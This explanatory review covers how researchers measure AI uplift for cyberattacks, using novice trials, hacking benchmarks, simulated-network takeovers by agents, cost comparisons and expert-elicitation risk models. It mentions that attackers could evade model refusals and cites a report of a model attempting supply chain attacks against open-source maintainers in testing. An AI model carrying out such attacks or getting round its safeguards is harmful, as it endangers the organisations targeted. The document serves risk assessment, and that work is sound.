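Completion rates for the two harder chains in the RAND trial were so close to zero that they could hardly show a difference, which is called a floor effect. Suppose AI triples the completion rate for a hard attack from 1% to 3%. With 40 people in each group, there is about a one in five chance that nobody in either group finishes. Yet the same tripling among real attackers would triple the expected harm.

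Counting completed steps can reveal progress that task completion rates miss. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave novices eight hacking tasks, each divided into steps. Some participants had code written by AI models from mid-2025, and others had only the internet. Across 101 attempts by 38 people, those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

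That is better evidence of an effect than RAND's completion rates, but how clear the effect looks depends on the analysis. When Che and colleagues instead combined the results task by task, a randomly chosen participant with AI code had a 59% chance of getting further than one without it, where 50% would mean no effect. The interval, 46% to 72%, includes 50%. The researchers attribute this to having only eight tasks.

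AI can help participants complete more steps of an attack without increasing the number who finish it. If it helps with the first two steps and nobody can do the fifth, participants get further but the completion rate stays at zero. RAND recommends concentrating on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could lead to many more successful attacks.

The novices in the RAND trial gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. In the real world, this effect might lead more people to attempt attacks, which is volume uplift, but the trial provides only weak evidence of how large that increase would be.

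*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a small case study of onboarding. It followed one student who used an AI agent on challenges from Austrian hacking competitions for almost a year. She was also one of the two researchers, and had about six years' experience with computer systems but none with hacking competitions. The agent gave her an overview of unfamiliar problems and a structure for working on them, and let her try many strategies quickly. It also raised problems of trust and dependence. With only one participant, the study can't show how much AI helps, but it suggests that a beginner may benefit as much from knowing what to try next as from finished code.

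Average completion times have a different bias, because they leave out everyone who failed. Suppose ten strong novices finish a task without AI in three hours each. With AI, the same ten would take an hour and a half each, and eight weaker people who would otherwise have failed would finish in six hours each. The average time would rise from three hours to three and a half, even though AI helped all 18 people. The bias can also go the other way, because the average can fall if AI misleads slow participants so badly that they give up.

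RAND's figures of 2.2 and 1.4 could therefore be too high or too low. The hacking contest may show the same bias. Help Net Security reported that, among teams that solved challenges, the AI teams were slightly slower on average than the human teams, although the best AI teams were several times faster than the best human ones. The AI average may include many weaker teams that would have solved nothing on their own.

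A better method is to compare the share of each whole group that has finished after one hour, two hours and so on, counting people who fail as unfinished throughout. Wan and colleagues did roughly this when they plotted the share of phases that people completed within a given number of minutes of starting them.

### Volunteers and criminals

Trial participants differ from attackers in ways that could make the measured uplift too large or too small. RAND's participants had eight hours for the challenges, while the ransomware crews in the previous section attack firms for a living. A persistent criminal might eventually succeed without AI, in which case AI mostly saves time. But someone who uses AI every day could get more from it than a volunteer. A researcher at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift because they don't know how to use the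 tool, but might succeed after six months of learning.

How participants are paid also affects the result, because someone who gets a flat fee for attending has little reason to keep trying after several failed attempts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that threat models often involve highly motivated people, and advises researchers to pay participants in a way that produces similar motivation.

About half of the participants with AI in the RAND trial had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals therefore seriously slowed about a fifth of the AI group. The trial tested models with their safeguards on, so the uplift could be larger for attackers who can avoid refusals or use a model without safeguards. The biology trial with 153 participants ran with the developers' safety classifiers off, so its result is closer to a measure of what the models could do.

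Safeguards can also change during a study. A researcher working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that the same model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If some participants use the model before such a change and others after it, their average result mixes the two versions and doesn't measure the effect of either.

The same researcher was concerned about whether the test environments were realistic enough for the measured uplift to be meaningful. RAND's test systems had no defenders watching for intruders. Defenders would make attacks harder for both groups, but their effect on uplift is harder to predict. Uplift would shrink if AI-assisted attackers set off more alarms, and grow if AI helped them avoid detection. Measuring this effect would require a trial with active defenders.

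Any trial also covers only a few routes of attack. A null result for exploiting software flaws is not evidence about phishing, which may be easier for AI to help with. Because RAND studied people below expert level, its results apply better to the amateurs and small groups at OC1 and OC2 than to the ten-person professional crews at OC3.

The evidence on experts is more limited. The 31 experts in Meta's study used a 2024 model for one hour. In the hacking contest, AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best human team beat the best AI team. These results are consistent with experts gaining less from AI, but the teams chose whether to use it.

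### The same challenges with newer models

The RAND result, published in May 2026, was soon out of date. In June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands and react to the results. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

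The original trial used models from August 2025 or earlier, and the new test reflects capabilities as of April 2026. Within about eight months, an agent could routinely complete attacks that almost no participant could complete with a chatbot.

The new test had no novices and no control group, so it was not a human uplift study. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now complete the challenges. This is reasonable because the prompts needed no expertise, but real novices might give up when the software stalls or fail to notice that it has gone wrong. The researchers also saw one model build on progress another model had already made on a system, so at least one success may have been easier than it looked.

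A biology study gives another reason not to apply old null results to new models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues examined what AI models had told participants in a 2025 laboratory trial. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate. If participants failed partly because of bad advice, better models could produce uplift even for equally inexperienced people.

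Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of hacking with 2026 models. If novices with an agent now succeed nine times out of ten on RAND's harder chains and those without AI almost never do, ten people in each group would probably be enough to show the difference. But the trial would then have a ceiling effect, because when nearly everyone with AI finishes, the results can't show whether a better model would help more. To measure that, researchers would need harder tasks, preferably with active defenders, which cost much more to build and staff.

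A new trial should also test AI working alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI did far better than novices without it, but often worse than the AI models alone. People can ignore or misunderstand good advice, so a trial of people using AI can underestimate what an attacker would achieve by handing the whole task to AI.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour hacking contest in which researchers recorded every exchange between participants and an AI assistant, and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. Adding a randomly assigned group without AI would let researchers separately measure how much AI helps a person and how much a person improves on AI working alone. The second measurement may matter more with the newest models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models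 crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a hardened test network without human help, but AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

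## Testing AI systems on hacking tasks

Automated tests measure what an AI system can do without a person's help. A tester connects a model to a computer with hacking tools, gives it a goal such as reading a protected file, and lets it enter commands and read the results until it succeeds or uses up its budget. Researchers call a model that works this way an agent. A program checks the outcome, so testers can repeat a task many times and on each new model. Doing this with volunteers would be far too expensive.

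Each kind of result can inform a different part of the formula for expected harm:

| Result | Risk factor it can inform | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success on an isolated challenge | Chance of success at one step | The other steps |
| Success on a flaw in real software | Chance of getting in | Whether worthwhile victims still run the flawed version |
| Success in a simulated network | Chance of completing several steps in a row | Usually, defenders who respond |
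| Cost per success | Attempts per attacker, perhaps number of attackers | Whether cost was what held attackers back |

None of these tests measures damage per success, because an agent's attack on a simulated company causes no real financial loss. They also have no control group, so a score can't be used to measure uplift until someone compares it with a baseline.

### Isolated challenges

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions. To pass a challenge, an agent must retrieve a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting one or more security flaws. The challenges cover skills such as breaking weak encryption, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code.

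Difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Unless they had hints, the 2024 models solved no challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, but most attempts at the quicker challenges succeeded. The time humans took was therefore a good guide to how difficult a challenge was for AI.

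It is a poor measure of labour, though. If five people work together for two hours, they may do ten hours of work. The fastest team in a professional competition is also far better than a typical criminal. The launch scores are for models that are now more than two years old, so they don't show what current models can do.

AISI has a similar suite of 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The hardest, expert-level tasks typically require at least ten years' experience. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, succeeded in 73% of its attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later figures of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That gap is too small to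 rank the two models. The 70-task version that AISI uses for historical comparisons has only eight expert-level tasks, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points.

### Flaws in real software

Many companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report security flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) recreates 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws that earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. For each flaw, an AI agent has three tasks: find it without being told what to look for, exploit it after reading a full description, and repair it. To check whether the agent found the flaw, a program runs the agent's exploit on the original software and on a repaired copy. The agent succeeds if the exploit works only on the original.

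With up to three attempts per task, the best scores by agents in 2025 were 12.5% for finding flaws, 67.5% for exploiting them and 90% for repairing them. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5% of the flaws but found only 5%. The exploitation score is more relevant to the ransomware crews in the earlier baseline, who break in through known flaws, while the score for finding flaws is more relevant to attackers who need zero-days. These scores are old too, but the distinction between finding and exploiting flaws still applies to newer models.

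A model may also have read about a flaw during training. In BountyBench, the eight agents found flaws worth $9,700, but $7,920 of that was for flaws that became public after the models' training data ended, so memory explains little of the result. It may explain more of GPT-6 Astra's 100% on another test, ExploitBench. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that ExploitBench supplies known browser flaws along with their fixes, and combines the model's results from five attempts. OpenAI warns that earlier exposure to the flaws may have inflated the score. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the score fell to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical flaws. The new tasks may also be harder, so memory may not account for all of the 61-point drop.

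Testers can avoid this problem by using current software with no planted flaw. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, did this with 226 challenges on real software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes work done with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of them and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
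|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The overall improvement is large, but the difficulty labels are unreliable. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on easy challenges than on medium or hard ones. An analyst who reads that a model "solves 39% of hard challenges" therefore learns little about which attackers could have solved them without AI.

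### How long a task AI can finish

AISI also summarises results on its suite of isolated tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The newer estimate covers growth since late 2024. Doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year (2^(12/8)), while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. METR's results for software engineering imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

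Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. At the February rate, a 16-minute horizon would take about 23 months to reach eight hours. But within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Some of the jump is because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time.

The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so AISI can no longer tell where the newest models would start to fail. Six tasks are also a small sample. If a model could reliably do only 61% of all tasks of this length, there would still be a 5% chance that it could do all six tasks picked at random. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, with few timings for the longest ones.

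A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean more risk. If AI progresses from one-hour to two-hour tasks, an attack becomes more likely to succeed only if a step of about that length was holding attackers back.

### Simulated networks

Isolated tasks don't test whether an AI system can connect steps, where an early mistake can ruin all the later ones. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

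In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. This is weak evidence of improvement because each version had only ten attempts. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second.

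The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version had failed it, but it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure was not evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment.

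These results don't carry over directly to the ransomware baseline, because the test network differs from the firms the baseline describes. The Last Ones has no defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, while the baseline assumes firms with reasonable basic security. Against those firms, a crew has an estimated 60% chance of getting into the network and then about an 11% chance of completing the remaining steps, or 6.4% overall. Replacing the 11% with the newer Mythos Preview's 60% would ignore this difference and raise the overall chance to 36%, more than five times the baseline.

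AISI's next result addressed part of this objection. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

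The network had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. According to Help Net Security, AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. The models had no passwords, but a mistake in the network's setup gave them access to internal systems from the start.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". The view is reasonable for what the models can do once inside an undefended internal network, since a larger budget or a human guide could improve the result. It does not hold for breaking in from outside, because the setup error made that part easier than AISI intended. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

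Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was more cautious about the result. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, so the lack of defenders is not a reason to dismiss the result.

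Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra would beat this network at least 78% of the time, but they don't show how well it would do against other networks. Estimating its chance of success against mid-sized firms in general requires tests on many different networks. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a way to generate them automatically from existing examples of single flaws. The researchers built 1,148 test networks covering 287 distinct chains of attack, and found that agents were much better at breaking into the first machines than at continuing through the network. Generated networks may be less realistic than those that experts build by hand, but they could show how much success varies between networks.

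### Attempts, budgets and ceilings

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. A model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five, if the attempts are independent. An attacker who is developing an exploit can practise on a private copy of the software as often as they like, so counting the best of several attempts makes sense. On a victim's network, a failed attempt may alert someone or get the flaw fixed, so the success rate of a single attempt is more relevant.

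The computing budget can matter just as much. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text roughly as long as a short word. AISI limits its isolated tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens in The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. Neither limit suits every attacker, because a state can afford more tokens than a hobbyist. AISI's charts of steps completed against tokens used are more useful than a single score, because an analyst can choose the budget that fits the attacker.

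Automated tests can have ceiling effects too. On Irregular's narrowly defined challenges, Sol succeeded in 94% of attempts to attack simulated networks. Astra succeeded in 100%, the most it could score, but that was only six points higher. On the real-system challenges, where both models had room to improve, Astra solved 2.5 times as many as Sol. An analyst who saw only the first result would badly underestimate the difference between the models.

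Zero Energy took five months to build and reached its ceiling in its first use, when both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

When AI systems score near the maximum on a test, a harder test can make further improvement measurable again. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes adding AI defenders that react to the attacker, after its researchers' own agents achieved success rates of 41% to 100% in fixed networks. A defender that improves with each generation of AI would keep the test difficult but make scores from different years hard to compare. To keep a consistent baseline, testers could run each new attacker against both the latest defender and an older, unchanged one.

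### Starting from what attackers find expensive

Most of these tests began with tasks that were easy to build and check. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind started instead with real attacks. They looked for the stages that took attackers the most resources, then chose tests to show whether AI could reduce the resources needed.

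The researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They asked ten of Google's hacking experts to estimate the working days and expenses that a typical Google security expert would need, without AI, to repeat each stage of 13 famous attacks, such as the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017 and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. The researchers valued labour at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any stage that accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

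The last column of this table shows how many attacks the same money would buy if AI made that stage free and every other stage cost the same:

| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Attacks for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing tools and exploits | 36% | 9 | × 1.56 |
| Researching the target | 19% | 7 | × 1.24 |
| Carrying out the final aim | 18% | 5 | × 1.21 |
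| Exploiting the flaw | 10% | 4 | × 1.11 |
| Delivering the attack | 8% | 4 | × 1.09 |
| Controlling the hacked machines | 6% | 3 | × 1.07 |
| Installing software | 3% | 2 | × 1.03 |

Even if AI did all the preparation for free, the attacker could afford only 56% more attacks, because 64% of the cost would remain. Halving the cost of every stage would double the number of attacks. This is a good reason to test the whole attack chain, including stages that make less impressive demonstrations than exploiting a flaw.

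The shares are rough estimates from one or two experts per attack, and a single case can distort an average. Excluding SolarWinds, for example, lowers the average cost of carrying out the final aim from $525,000 to $16,500 in the attacks where that step was a bottleneck. Famous attacks are also unusually ambitious, so a ransomware crew that rents its software probably spends a much smaller share of its effort on preparation.

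Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a now-obsolete Google model, on 50 unpublished challenges, and it solved 11. It succeeded in 40% of the tasks that involved avoiding detection or identification, but only about 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that AI evaluations had paid too little attention to hiding and to staying inside a network. The more recent Astra results support testing these skills separately. On Irregular's narrowly defined challenges, Astra scored 100% at exploiting flaws but 52% at evasion, barely above Sol's 51%.

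The DeepMind framework is less complete at its final stage. The researchers propose a "cost differential score" to measure how much a model reduces the cost of an attack, which they compare to tracking inflation with a basket of goods. But their main results are success rates. A model that solves 40% of the puzzles for one stage of an attack could cut the cost of that stage by more than 40%, or by nothing if the unsolved puzzles are the ones an attacker needs. Measuring the saving would require comparing the time and money people spend on the same tasks with and without AI.

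### Comparing the cost of AI with the cost of labour

A failed attempt costs money too, so the basic calculation is:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows why the division matters. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. But AISI reports no complete attack by any of the four, so these figures aren't costs per success and don't show that DeepSeek is the cheapest way to take over the network. AISI also compared pairs of models on isolated tasks that both always solved. The costs there are per success, though only for tasks easy enough for both models. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek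 V4-Pro.

How an agent's cost compares with a person's depends heavily on the person's wage. The 20 hours of expert work in The Last Ones would cost $5,000 at DeepMind's figure of $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour. It would cost $300 at the $30,000 a year that Murray and colleagues assumed for a Russian security professional. If an agent's runs cost $85 each and 3 in 10 succeed, each success costs about $283, which is about an 18th of the cost at the higher wage but almost the same as the cost at the lower one. The confidence interval for 3 in 10 gives a range of $130 to about $1,270 per success. Mythos Preview's runs may have cost more than $85, and a human expert would sometimes fail as well.

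For Zero Energy, the cost per run is close to the cost per success because every completed run succeeded. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the $168 median is a better guide to what an attacker would pay. For $168, an attacker could hire the Google expert for 40 minutes or the Russian professional for 11 hours. AISI's published figures don't include how long a human expert would take to break in, so nobody can calculate the saving. The five months it took to build the network can't be used as an estimate of that time, because building a network is a different job from attacking it.

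The costs listed in BountyBench are easy to misread. OpenAI's coding agent with the o3 model found five of the 40 flaws, with bounties worth $3,720 in total, at a listed cost of $123. That is almost certainly the total for all 40 tasks, or about $25 for each flaw found. The table's caption appears to give costs "per task", which would make the total $4,920, or $984 for each flaw found, more than the average bounty of $744. But another agent in the table has a listed cost of $368, and if that were for a single task, the agent's token limits would imply a price of at least $150 per million tokens, far more than OpenAI charged for o3.

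Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that smaller companies have been safe from expert hackers mainly because such hackers are rare and have better targets, and that AI will remove this protection by making the difficult steps cheap. This is plausible, but the article gives no cost for any attack, with or without AI. Irregular is also a vendor, and the danger it describes increases demand for its work.

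In its Astra results, Irregular also says that Astra's successful runs were "substantially less expensive" than Sol's if both models had the same price per token. This compares the models' token use, not what an attacker would pay, and it leaves out failed runs. If all attempts cost the same, Astra's higher success rate alone would cut the cost per solved challenge by 60%. To check the claim, outsiders would need Irregular's total spending, including on failed runs, and the time human experts take on the same challenges.

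Even an accurate cost comparison may not predict more attacks, because labour is cheap relative to what ransomware crews earn. In the ransomware baseline, an attempt takes about five person-days. At a salary of $30,000 a year, that costs about $600 per attempt, or $9,400 per success, compared with an average ransom of $165,000. If the labour were free, the crew's profit would rise by less than 6% of revenue. But the crew has only six people for this work, which limits how many attempts it can make. If AI halved the time per attempt, the same people could make twice as many, provided they could also handle twice as many negotiations. The most useful result for estimating volume uplift would be the number of skilled hours AI saves per attempt, which none of these benchmarks measures.

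## Turning test results into a change in risk

Benchmark scores show which hacking tasks an AI system can complete, but calculating expected harm requires values for the four risk factors. No data connect the scores to those values, so somebody has to judge, for example, how many more ransomware crews there would be if AI could find flaws of a given difficulty.

Murray and colleagues turned these judgments into a procedure and applied it to their nine attack scenarios. They advise against basing decisions on the exact results. But they published the estimates for ransomware against small and medium firms, where the baseline was $102 million a year, so anyone can repeat the arithmetic and see where it can mislead.

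### From a score to a set of solved tasks

The researchers considered two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the questions were multiple choice or because another AI model graded the answers. They kept Cybench, which uses competition challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws. They used BountyBench to help estimate the risk factors for the number of crews, the number of attempts and the early steps of the attack, and Cybench for lateral movement, encryption, the chance that a victim pays, and the damage.

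Some of these pairings are weak. Murray and colleagues use Cybench's cryptography puzzles as evidence about ransom negotiations, reasoning that better encryption gives criminals more leverage. They concede that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

Next, the researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty. Cybench tasks are already ordered by the fastest human team's time. BountyBench has no reliable equivalent, so the researchers had an AI model rank its tasks in four ways, including by estimating how long a person would need and by repeatedly removing the easiest remaining task. They merged the lists with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its position on each list. A cybersecurity expert then checked part of the result.

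The ranking lets the researchers describe any AI system by the hardest task it can solve, but real systems don't solve tasks in order. OpenAI's coding agent with the o3 model had solved five BountyBench tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113. The researchers therefore treated the agent as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved just two of those and three much harder ones.

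For Cybench, they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved about 20 tasks, and placed it at the 20th task. These two results define "late-2025 capability" in the risk model. A second level, "saturation", describes a hypothetical AI system that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks. The results in the previous section suggest that the newest systems are closer to saturation than to late-2025 capability, although those results come from different tests.

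### What the experts had to estimate

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. In a typical question, the experts estimated the chance that a crew that had completed one step of the attack would complete the next, if the crew had an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain point in the ranking. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

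The scenario has ten factors to estimate. The researchers left out four attack steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, since AI could not improve them much. With five tasks from each benchmark, each expert answered 50 questions, then answered them again after an online discussion led by people with strong forecasting records. This procedure, called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), took too long to repeat for the other eight scenarios.

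The discussion brought out several disagreements that a benchmark score could not settle:

- On the number of crews, some experts thought that the main barrier to becoming a ransomware affiliate was not technical. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code, but victims are less likely to take an unknown group's threats seriously.
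- On attempts, the experts agreed that AI could automate much of the slow technical work. They were less sure that crews would want to attack more often, because this could attract attention.
- On running software inside the network, some argued that an established crew already has the skill, so AI would mostly help the weaker crews. That would raise the average success rate, but by less if the weaker crews also carry out fewer attacks.
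- On gaining administrator rights, some thought the outcome depended mainly on how the victim had set up its systems. Others thought that AI could help a crew move faster at a stage when defenders often notice intruders.

The experts differed far more on quantities, such as the number of crews, than on probabilities. The gap widened as the tasks got harder, partly because nobody has seen what attackers would do with an AI system that can do the harder tasks. Probabilities also can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart two estimates can be.

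Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as people probably should when eight other specialists think differently. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.80. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every task linked to one factor. Each of the nine experts counts for 11% of the result, so mistakes like these matter.

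### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the human experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it descriptions of five specialists to imitate and had it break down each benchmark task, reason about what solving the task would imply, and give an estimate with a range. A second round didn't noticeably improve the estimates, so they used only one round. A human expert checked all the values for implausible ones.

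To test this method, the researchers also ran it on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, which could mean that giving one AI model five descriptions doesn't produce five independent opinions.

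The gap between the human and simulated experts on quantities matters more than their agreement on probabilities, because the formula multiplies the factors. If the simulated experts' figures for crews and for attempts were both 70% too low, expected harm would be 9% of what it should be (0.3 × 0.3). The human experts estimated much larger increases in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

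That doesn't show that the humans were right. Their average was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a small share of very high estimates accounted for much of the average. Suppose eight experts think AI doubles the harm and a ninth thinks it multiplies it by 50. The average is then about 7.3. The ninth may know something the others don't, but an analyst should report the disagreement as well as the average.

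The human and simulated experts' estimates also aren't fully comparable, because they are based on different tasks. The human experts had answered questions about fewer tasks, so the researchers had to use the nearest one available to represent late-2025 capability. On Cybench, the fastest human team took 11 minutes to solve that task, compared with 43 minutes for the task used with the simulated experts. On BountyBench, the researchers describe the human experts' task as 13th in difficulty but list it as 16th, which would put it beyond their cut-off of 14th.

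### From estimates to a distribution

Each expert's answers then become probability distributions. For a chance of success, Murray and colleagues use a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β, that set its shape. Its average and its most likely value, called the mode, are:

mean = α ÷ (α + β)

mode = (α − 1) ÷ (α + β − 2), when α and β are both above 1

With α = 4 and β = 2, for example, the most likely chance of success is 75% but the average is 67%, because the curve extends further below its peak than above it. A computer adjusts α and β until the curve matches the expert's best guess and range.

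Quantities have no natural upper limit, so the researchers model them with a PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched between a lowest and a highest value. Its mean is the weighted average used earlier for the baseline, in which the most likely value counts four times. They choose the lowest and highest values so that the distribution fits the expert's range, and they require the lowest to be above zero.

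A Bayesian network, a graph that links uncertain quantities by showing which depend on which, then combines these distributions. Here the benchmark results sit at the top, and each risk factor depends on one of them. If B stands for the benchmark results and p₁ to p₉ for the chances of completing each step given the one before, then:

chance of success given B = p₁(B) × p₂(B) × … × p₉(B)

Strictly, each chance should depend on every earlier step. Using only the previous one gives the right answer if a crew can't complete a step without having completed all those before it. For ransomware, the harm is then:

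annual harm = crews × attempts per crew × chance of success × (chance of payment × ransom + recovery cost)

The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies them. For the simulated experts, Murray and colleagues repeated this 100,000 times. Using one expert per draw preserves that expert's general outlook, so an expert who expects many more crews and many more attempts produces some very high totals. Mixing values from different experts would hide those cases.

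### Higher risk in seven scenarios, lower in two

With late-2025 AI, estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for email fraud by amateurs, because the simulated experts thought AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients. At saturation, where AI can solve every benchmark task, estimated harm was generally higher still. For sabotage of a large electricity company, for example, the simulated experts thought that late-2025 AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that AI at saturation probably could.

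The results show no consistent pattern by attackers' skill. They also give little sign that AI lets ransomware crews move on to larger firms, since more crews attacked small firms while the number attacking large ones barely changed. For electricity companies, the large target had a bigger rise in attackers than the small one, but a smaller rise in successful attacks.

Claude simulated the experts who gave these estimates, so agreement between the nine scenarios is weak evidence. If Claude systematically underestimates how many people would take up hacking, the same error would affect every scenario.

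In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, late-2025 AI appeared to reduce the harm. One explanation Murray and colleagues give is that the simulated experts expected unreliable AI tools to slow attackers down or mislead them. This is possible, but attackers could stop using a tool that made them less effective. The simulated experts acknowledged that a leading state's hackers would probably limit the problem.

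The other explanation is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, even though they could see the baseline's range. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 20, with a lowest value of 10 and a highest of 120, which gives a PERT mean of 35. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI the number is most likely 22, with a lowest value of 15 and a highest of 35. The most likely value has risen by 10%, but the mean has fallen to 23 because the expert's range leaves out the small chance of a very large number.

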